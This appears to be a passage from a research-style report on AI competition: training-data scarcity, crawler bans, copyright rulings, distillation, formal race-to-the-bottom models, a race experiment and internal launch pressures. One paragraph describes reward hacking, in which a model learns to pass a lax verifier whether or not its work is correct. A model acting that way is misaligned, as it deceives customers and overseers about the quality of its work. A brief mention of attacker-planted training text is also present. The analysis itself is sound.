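Rewriting can still help a model learn more from the same page. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) gave small models a tenth of the text they would normally need. They had another model rephrase the text or turn it into exercises such as questions and answers, and rewarded that model for staying faithful to the source. This made the text 3.4 to 5.2 times as useful for training as repeating it would have. The same gain for the largest models would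 delay the shortage by 1.3 to 1.8 years, but it is very uncertain whether they would see that gain, because they are hundreds of times bigger than the models Yu and Xiong trained.

Without such care, synthetic data can make models worse. Rare words, facts and situations gradually disappear when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. Researchers have produced this effect in experiments, but the idea that it makes deployed models less safe is conjecture.

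Reusing data also has limits. Earlier experiments summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text, but that the benefit then fades quickly. The stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes this benefit. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which repeating a small part of the data many times made models worse at predicting text they hadn't seen.

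Researchers disagree about whether developers are running out of text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* states that developers have exhausted the high-quality public text, whereas Yu and Xiong call it underused. *FLUX* (2026) attributes the shortage to poor filtering, and reports that its filter kept 50 billion tokens from a single web crawl, compared with 40 billion for a leading alternative. Part of the disagreement is over what running out means, because a developer may have collected nearly all the good text and still train models that learn far less from it than they could.

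### Websites that refuse crawlers

Developers collect text from the web with crawlers, programs that automatically visit sites and copy what they find. A site can declare its pages off limits by listing the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt, which has no legal force, or by forbidding crawling in its terms of service.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used archived copies of 14,000 web domains behind three popular training collections to track the sites' rules for crawlers from 2016 to April 2024. By the end of that period, sites holding about 5% of all tokens in C4, one of the collections, completely barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the figure was 28%. Most of the increase came within one year, after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that sites could block. News sites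 changed the most, with the share of their text under a full ban rising from 3% to nearly 45%.

The bans affected some developers far more than others. Among C4's largest sites, those that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, while those that barred Anthropic held 13.3% and those that barred Meta held 4.1%. Sites holding 13.3% of the text also barred Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that many researchers rely on. A university team can therefore lose access to data because of a dispute between publishers and companies.

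Longpre and colleagues expected full bans to cover another 2–4% of the text by April 2025. These numbers are now old, and they measure the restrictions that sites requested, not whether crawlers complied. Terms of service forbade or limited the use of 45% of C4, but most crawlers did not follow such terms.

If developers respect the bans, their data will contain less news and discussion and more text from shops and organisations, and models may know less about recent events. A more serious worry is that developers will turn to sources they can't check, including some that attackers may have filled with text meant to change how a model behaves. The bans are well documented, but the audit doesn't show developers moving to worse sources or any large-scale harm as a result.

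### Copyright and licences

Books and professional archives are valuable because editors have already removed most of the low-quality material. In the US, the fair use rule lets people copy copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Courts give particular weight to whether the copy serves a new purpose (a "transformative" use) and whether it harms the market for the original.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, bought and scanned some books and downloaded others from pirate sites. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books and scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He did not excuse the pirated copies. According to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library even after deciding not to train on them.

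Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, which implies roughly 500,000 works. The settlement covers only what Anthropic did up to 25 August 2025, and excludes its models' output.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors, because they had offered no meaningful evidence that the output of Meta's models would flood the market for their books. But he limited the decision to those authors and warned that copying books without permission to train models would often be illegal.

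The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled the other way, in a case about a simpler product. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused it a licence, so ROSS bought training material from a third party that had used Westlaw's summaries of court rulings, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). On 29 September 2026 the court held that this was not fair use. ROSS could have trained on the court rulings themselves, which are free, and its tool had the same purpose as Westlaw.

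The court also counted harm to a growing market for licensing training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) points out that this is hard to reconcile with the California rulings. Alsup held that authors have no right to that market, and Chhabria considered the argument circular because an owner loses a licence fee only if the law already requires the developer to pay one. But the ROSS court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool found existing passages and couldn't write new text. OpenAI asked a New York court in September 2026 to rule that its own training was fair use, and that case is still pending.

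It is therefore well documented that careless copying can lead to a large bill, but less clear that competition caused the copying. A developer may download pirated books to beat a rival, but it may also do so to save money, and Anthropic could have bought lawful copies. Anthropic also survived the bill. At the same price per work, a library ten times as large would cost $15 billion, which could ruin a smaller developer and leave its customers without a model, though that outcome is conjecture. ROSS no longer operates, but that alone doesn't show that the lawsuit was responsible.

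Licences avoid the lawsuits but favour companies that can afford them. By mid-2024, OpenAI and Google were signing deals for text from the discussion site Reddit and from news publishers, as O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Rivals can buy the same text unless a licence is exclusive, which would shut them out much as Thomson Reuters shut out ROSS while using the same summaries to train its own AI search products. If the appeals ruling makes licences more common, as it may, large developers could end up with archives that small ones can't match, but there is little evidence so far of such a large advantage.

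### Users' conversations

Conversations with chatbots show developers what people want from a model, which most web pages don't. Longpre and colleagues compared such conversations with the web text used to train AI models and found that much of the text is a poor match for the tasks people bring to chatbots.

Chatbot conversations also produce a lot of text. A 2024 report cited by Villalobos and colleagues put the output of OpenAI's models at 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek used to train its 2026 model, though a chatbot learns less from its own words than from its users' questions and corrections.

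Companies get permission to train on users' data through their terms of service. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' conversations with Claude unless they opted out. Few people read such terms closely, so the default can determine whether millions of conversations are used for training. Media groups in Brazil and Norway, however, sued Meta over some of its new terms and reported in 2026 that courts had suspended them, according to The Rio Times. Because the plaintiffs were publishers, the orders are weak evidence of how courts would treat terms covering private chats.

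Private messages are a larger and more troubling source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. They write that training on this text would be a grave violation of privacy, and a model might reveal personal details to strangers. Adding all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. The text is also split between competing companies, so no single developer could use it all.

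That split could help companies that already have many users. A popular service collects more conversations, which may improve its model and attract still more users, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. A developer with fewer users may gain nearly as much from a well-chosen sample, since another request to shorten an email adds very little once a model has been trained on many like it.

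### Expert examples and practice environments

Some skills rarely appear in public text. People publish finished computer programs, for example, but seldom every mistake they made while writing them. Developers therefore pay specialists to write worked examples, which is practical only in small amounts. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day could write 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

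Practice environments let a model learn by trial and error. In the process *K2-Horizon* describes, the model works in a setting such as a search engine, an isolated computer or a conversation with a simulated customer. A program called a verifier scores the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The team trained separate versions of its largest model for five areas, including search and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one.

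A good verifier is often the hardest part to build. Checking whether a legal memo gives sound advice, for example, is much harder than checking whether a program passes a test. Demand has attracted new companies, including Mechanize, a start-up that builds virtual workplaces for training AI. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on Epoch AI's forecasts of the data stock, left to help run it.

A developer in a hurry might use a verifier that accepts some incorrect work. The model would then learn to produce work that passes the verifier whether or not it is correct, and might do the same in its work for customers. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the K2-Horizon team audited its own models for it. Competition may plausibly lead developers to use worse verifiers, but there is little evidence that it does. Developers rarely publish how they make their data, so outsiders can't tell whether quality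 has fallen.

### Copying a rival's model

A developer can also skip much of this work through *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model that already has the skill. The technique is ordinary and useful, and DeepSeek used it to combine several of its own specialised models into one. A developer can do a cruder version with a competitor's product by sending it many questions and training on the replies.

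In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers in February 2026. Such claims are difficult to check from outside because the accuser, which sells a competing product, holds the account records. A model may also resemble another without deliberate copying, since the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text.

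Copying could spread risk in two ways. The student may pick up the teacher's skill at a dangerous task without the safeguards the teacher's developer placed around it. It may also pick up the teacher's mistakes, so that two apparently independent models fail on the same problem. Both effects are plausible, but the accusations don't establish that either has happened. Copying also helps competition by letting smaller developers catch up without a giant dataset or a huge number of users.

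### How data compare with compute

The evidence of a race is much stronger for computing power than for data. Chip buyers sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and suppliers report being sold out years ahead. Developers disclose far less about data and seem to spend far less on it. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that leading AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, though they expected this to reverse if data became the main limit.

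Some writers doubt that data give the leading developers much of an advantage. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls their lead in pretraining data "largely illusory", because anyone can process the same web pages, digitised books and computer code. This argument is persuasive for public text, and the openly released training data for K2-Horizon support it, but it is much weaker for conversations and practice environments, which a company can keep to itself. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* argues that AI is coming to depend on more private and personal data. If so, developers may increasingly compete for the data that outsiders find hardest to inspect.

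A shortage of text could also intensify the race for chips, because most ways of saving data use more compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that, with unlimited compute, a developer could match the results of its baseline method with about a fifth of the data, partly by training several models and combining them. That figure is for a small collection of 200 million tokens, though the paper's projections suggest that the saving would persist with more text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the most out of repeated text can take so many sequential training steps that the method becomes impractical for a developer with a deadline. A company racing to launch therefore has more reason than one with plenty of chips and time to look for new data, including data it has no clear right to use.

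## When do rivals cut back on safety, according to models and experiments?

In formal models, rivals cut back on safety when a little extra speed can decide who wins, and when losing to a rival is nearly as bad for them as a disaster. They take more care when a disaster would harm them more than the extra speed would help, or when customers and courts penalize carelessness. The models don't show how strong these effects are at real companies, because most of their numbers are assumptions, and the experimental evidence is limited. The models are more useful for identifying what someone would need to know about the AI industry before calling its competition dangerous.

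### A race in which care costs speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a *capability*, c, which represents its skill and resources and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a *safety level*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

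The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is *enmity*, or how much a team minds a rival's success. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position. We can therefore look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s and none gains by changing it alone. Suppose one team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount d.

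The cut hurts the team only if the team wins, because the losers' safety levels don't matter. The team wins with probability 1/n, and the cut lowers by d the probability that its system is safe, so the expected loss of safety is d/n.

The cut also brings extra wins. The chance that the team's capability falls short of the best rival's by less than d is d/μ, whatever the rival's capability, and in those cases the cut turns a loss into a win. Allowing for the chance of disaster, a win is worth s and a loss is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win gains the team es. The expected benefit is therefore esd/μ.

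In equilibrium the cost equals the benefit, so d/n = esd/μ, which gives

s = μ/(ne).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams simply choose s = 1 and there is no risk.

With μ = e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80%. Extra rivals make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose is less likely to cause a disaster by cutting safety, while the cut improves its chances of winning by just as much as before.

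Both figures depend heavily on enmity, and e = 1 is extreme for a commercial race, because a company that comes second usually still has something to sell. If losing to a safe rival leaves a team with 60% of the value of winning, e is 0.4, and the risk with five teams falls from 80% to 50%. If the losing team keeps 80%, the risk disappears. Enmity is highest for a company that would go bankrupt if it lost, since its owners get nothing whether a rival succeeds or a disaster happens. Developers that have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of compute may be closer to that position than one would expect from their products alone, although the model doesn't include debts.

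The spread of capability matters just as much. When it is wide (μ = 5), five teams choose full safety even if e = 1, because a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins. The danger is therefore greatest among many closely matched rivals for whom losing would be disastrous.

The model also makes strong assumptions. Each team chooses once and can't respond to the others, every precaution slows a team down, and only one team gets the prize. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result, as happens in later models.

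### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

In this model, teams tend to take less care once they know how their capabilities compare. If there are two teams with e = 1, each knows both teams' capabilities, and one leads by 0.2, then a leader that chooses a safety level of 0.5 will lose. The other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it will do so because it gets nothing from the leader's success. The leader can be sure of winning against a rival that takes no precautions only by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, which makes the risk of disaster 80%.

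More generally, when e = 1 the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), which is smaller than the safety level of μ/n that teams choose when they know nothing. The table gives the risk of disaster when μ = e = 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know all capabilities (average) |
|---|---|---|
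| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

A team that knows nothing has to consider that cutting back on safety probably won't change the result. Once two teams can see that they are close, each knows that a cut will change it. A wide lead lets the leader take more care, but no team can be more than fully safe, so very wide leads can't make up for the close races. With two teams and μ = 4, for example, teams that know nothing choose full safety, while teams that know everything face an average risk of about 23%, all of it from races in which the lead is less than 1.

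This result doesn't hold for every kind of race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work by Emery-Xu and colleagues in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk. The exception is a fiercely competitive race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The Armstrong model fits that description well, because the highest score always wins and a team that is slightly behind can overtake by cutting safety slightly.

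### Does expensive compute make developers more careful?

In the model that Jensen and colleagues built, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's performance, so a small lead helps without settling the matter. If a developer spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it gets

p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

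Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. A and B are constants, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of safety). If θ is 2, the factor is about 0.71, and the odds fall to 2.8 to 1 (74%). If θ is 0.5, the factor is about 1.19, and the chance of safety rises to 83%. A higher price has the opposite effect because developers buy less compute.

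A chip shortage could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues chose their formula for performance because many experiments support it. They found far less research on how safety improves with compute, though results on some safety benchmarks fit the same pattern.

In the same model, a large enough compute subsidy for only one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. The other developers can then hardly compete, so the subsidised one can use its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the developer may use it mainly to improve performance.

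Helping a weaker developer catch up can also reduce safety. When safety gets much harder to achieve as performance rises, narrowing the gap between two developers encourages both to cut back on safety, and subsidising the stronger one is often safer. Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising the more safety-conscious developer, by which they mean the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. This typically improves safety if its beliefs are very different from its competitors', but often reduces safety if they are only somewhat different.

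These results come from computer solutions rather than general proofs. In the model, developers can't enter or leave the race, and having one dominant developer has no drawbacks.

### When customers and courts reward care

So far, safety has mostly been a handicap. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company can benefit from being careful because of customers, liability and reputation. If they are right, stronger competition could improve safety, because a careless company would lose business to a careful one.

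Jensen and colleagues' model allows for markets where performance depends on safety. Few people would buy a self-driving car that drove well but crashed often, so a company can't perform well in that market without being safe. In such a market, θ would be low or even negative, and developers would face little or no trade-off between performance and safety.

Two small changes to the Armstrong model give an idea of how strong these rewards would have to be. First, suppose customers prefer safe products, and that this makes up for a fraction k of the ground a team loses by taking precautions. A cut in safety then improves a team's score by only 1 − k times as much, and the equilibrium becomes

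s = μ/(ne(1 − k)).

With five teams and μ = e = 1, the risk falls from 80% to 60% if customers make up for half of the lost ground, and disappears only once they make up for 80% of it. With two teams, the risk disappears once they make up for half.

Now drop the customers and suppose instead that a court makes the winner pay L if its system causes a disaster. Repeating the earlier calculation gives

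s = (μ(1 + L)/n + L)/(e + L),

again with a maximum of 1. If the penalty is as large as the prize, L is 1, and the risk with five teams falls from 80% to 30%. With two teams it falls from 50% to zero. A penalty a quarter as large as the prize only gets five teams down to 60%.

Liability looks effective here because the court always identifies the culprit and always makes it pay. In practice, a company can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $50 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $50 billion disaster as a $500 billion one. The developer may also doubt that anyone could trace the harm to its model.

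Customers are also limited in how much they can push developers toward safety. The buyer of an unsafe car is likely to be inside it when it crashes, but a hospital attacked by criminals using a model may never have been the developer's customer. A business can easily check a model's price and speed, but finding out whether the model helps attackers may take months of testing. A developer's reputation suffers only if people learn about a failure, and a very rare failure may not happen until long after the developer has won the market.

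Competition is therefore most likely to reward safety when failures are frequent, easy to notice and harmful to paying customers. For example, a chatbot that keeps inventing legal cases will lose law firms as customers. Systemic risks are mostly rare and harmful to outsiders, so competition is least likely to reward developers for reducing them. Competition could still reduce these risks indirectly if the work that makes a model reliable also makes it less dangerous.

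### When a shared danger holds both rivals back

A disaster may also ruin the companies that cause it, which gives them a selfish reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger until one of the developers gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can strike at any time and end both developers' profits for good.

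A developer's profits grow at rate a when its own capability advances at full speed and shrink at rate b when its rival's does, where a is greater than b. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever a developer is ahead of safety research. Suppose the developers start level with each other and with safety research. They can *race*, both advancing at full speed forever, or *pace*, both advancing at speed g.

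Each developer's profits grow at a − b if both race, but at only g(a − b) if both pace. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to growth but brings a hazard of λ. When λ is smaller than the added growth, racing is more profitable even when both developers do it, and no threat or promise between them can sustain pacing.

If its rival always races, a developer in the lead can avoid the hazard for a while by slowing to g, but it gives up (1 − g)a of growth and lets the rival catch up. The leader prefers to keep racing unless λ is greater than (1 − g)a.

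Suppose a year at full speed raises a developer's profits by 20%, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety research moves at half speed. These are invented figures, but they show the three possible outcomes:

- If the hazard is below 5% a year, the developers race.
- Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing can last. Both developers would earn more by pacing, but neither wants to slow down unless it expects the other to.
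- Above 10%, pacing can last and constant racing can't.

In the middle range, the developers mostly lack trust in each other, and an agreement could help both. In the low range, they have nothing to agree on. They would knowingly accept a 4% chance each year of a permanent disaster, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted some of society's losses. Even when the hazard is high, developers race on if the leader is already so far ahead of safety research that waiting for it to catch up costs too much.

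Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider developers that see each other's progress only when a model is released, after a fixed delay. A developer can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the figures above, a hazard of 6% and a discount rate of 15% a year, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about two years. With a hazard of 8%, it can last with delays of up to eight years. If everything in the industry happened ten times as fast, the two-year limit would shrink to eleven weeks.

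Transparency helps in this model, although it was harmful in the Armstrong model. Teams in the Armstrong model learn about each other before making their only decision, and they use the information mainly to judge how much safety they must give up to win. In this model, developers keep making decisions, so a rival that can see a burst of speed can respond to it, which makes the burst less worthwhile. Real developers observe and respond to each other over several years, which favours this model, but a final sprint to an important launch might look more like the Armstrong model.

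### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

Even a developer with no rivals would want to finish eventually, so competition doesn't account for all of its speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition from that of the developer's own wish to finish. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers always devotes 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. Because the safety share is fixed, being careful in this model means advancing capabilities slowly enough for safety research to keep up.

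A developer will accept one more month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. Gan measures this by the cumulative hazard, which adds up the danger over the whole takeoff period. The month must reduce it by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much they prefer profits now to profits later. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the month has to reduce the cumulative hazard by about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for everyone, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

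Impatience alone accounts for that 0.25%. The externality adds another 0.5%, because each developer counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The contest for the market adds the remaining 7.5%. Gan calculates what would happen if either the externality or the contest were removed.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
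| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the externality has already been removed. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger also has less reason to resist the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65% of the difference. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race from 75% to 25%, that average falls to 44%, and the externality becomes the larger cause.

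These numbers look more precise than they are. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability, and then chooses κ so that the model produces that result. As Gan acknowledges, this partly builds a large role for the contest into the calculation. If the other assumptions are right, the exercise does show that impatience and the externality can't explain such a fast race on their own. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

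The model's results also depend on the number of developers. When there are two, they spend 11% of their compute on capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. When there are four or five, they spend 95%, and the chance rises to 81%. Gan assumes that each new developer brings its own compute, and that the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down as rivals join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

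According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed and finds that dividing them among more companies shifts them towards speed. The assumption of fixed resources may fit better while chips are scarce, because a new developer then mostly takes chips that others would have used. In both models, more rivals mean more risk, but for different reasons.

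In Gan's model, one careful developer reduces the risk far less than a common rule would. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of compute they devote to capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. More safety research also has a limited effect. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the developers respond by using 75% of their compute for capability, and the risk falls only to 54%.

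### What people did in an experimental race

In the models, decision-makers calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players also earned points each round.

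| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

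Two people who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points on average. The table shows what they would earn by always choosing Unsafe, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk of setback | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 7 points | 56% |

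People played about equally safely at 90% and at 60%, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would play more safely at 90%. People's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how they played either. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often than each of the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, and both differences were just statistically significant.

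Even that comparison is imperfect, because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

The headline findings came from further analysis of the data. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A more detailed analysis let this effect vary with the player's own last move and position, and found odds 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for participants who had just played Safe. People therefore seemed to copy their rivals' risk-taking. But in the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than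 others, the comparable figure was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. A more accurate claim would be that falling behind may tempt previously cautious participants to choose Unsafe.

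Fernández Domingos and Han state that these central findings were exploratory, meaning they looked for the patterns after their original predictions had failed. With enough comparisons, a few will look convincing by chance, so another team would need to repeat the experiment with these patterns fixed as predictions beforehand. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the results as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

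The game also differs from the AI industry in two important ways. First, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid all danger by deliberately finishing second. In a real race, coming second doesn't protect a company from a disaster its rival causes. Second, nobody outside the game could be hurt, which removes the externality that causes much of the danger in the models.

Most importantly, the experiment compared levels of risk within a race, but had no group of people who developed the same technology without a rival. Such people might have chosen Unsafe just as often, since it paid more in every round.

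## How does competition change decisions inside a company?

Competition gives the people who decide when a model is ready more to lose by waiting. A rival's launch can mean a deadline, a tighter budget or a threat to the value of their shares. They may knowingly accept more danger, as decision-makers do in formal models of AI races. Research on accidents in other industries suggests that they may also take on more danger without noticing, because each shortcut is small and nothing goes wrong after most of them.

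### How pressure reaches a launch decision

Testers need a nearly finished model, so safety tests come late in the schedule and lose time when earlier stages run late. Suppose a developer has promised customers a June launch after twelve weeks of tests, and training finishes four weeks late. If the developer keeps the launch date, the testers get eight weeks, even though nobody has judged that eight weeks are enough.

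Pay gives people another reason to keep to the date, since many employees of AI developers own part of the company. If a Tarn manager had shares worth $5 million, a delay that lowered the company's value by 10% would cost the manager $500,000. In the earlier example, cutting the tests raised the chance of missing a serious flaw by one percentage point. Even if such a flaw made the shares worthless, the manager's expected loss from cutting the tests would be only $50,000, and neither amount includes the harm to hospital patients.

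Investors don't always punish delay, however. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock-market debut, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise may have had other causes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

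A safety warning delays a launch only if it reaches someone with the authority to stop it. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic launched it slightly late. Competition didn't override the warning in this case, but heeding it delayed the launch by only a few days, and the decision depended on one person.

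A board may struggle to enforce its decision to remove a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff rebelled, the company rehired him, and several of the directors who had removed him stepped down. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified in May 2026 that the reasons for the dismissal included concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston (2026). She was testifying in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but its verdict doesn't settle whether the board had good reasons to dismiss him.

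Altman also testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he is right, the cost of competing affected who controls the company as well as how it uses its chips.

Some warnings never reach anyone with authority. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way specialised teams and layers of management keep related information apart, even when nobody is hiding anything. At Tarn, the testers might know about a worrying result and the sales team about a contract that depends on the June launch, while the manager above them sees only a one-line summary of each.

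Companies can also discourage employees from speaking out. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

When safety staff leave, a company loses their influence as well as their knowledge. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People change jobs for many reasons, though, and if they move to a rival, the industry keeps their skills.

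Developers also rely on contractors to prepare data, build practice environments and run tests. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this can go wrong. Organisations may share data without adequate documentation, people may alter data from a field they don't understand, and poor quality control may let test questions leak into the training data, which makes the test scores unreliable. A developer in a hurry has less time to catch such mistakes. But the list doesn't show how often they happen, or whether competition makes them more common.

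### Drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how ordinary attempts to save money and effort can end in an accident. He pictured an organisation's work as a point moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can cope with, and crossing the third means losing control of hazards. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid exhaustion. Both kinds of change push the organisation towards the third boundary, and often nobody knows exactly where that is.

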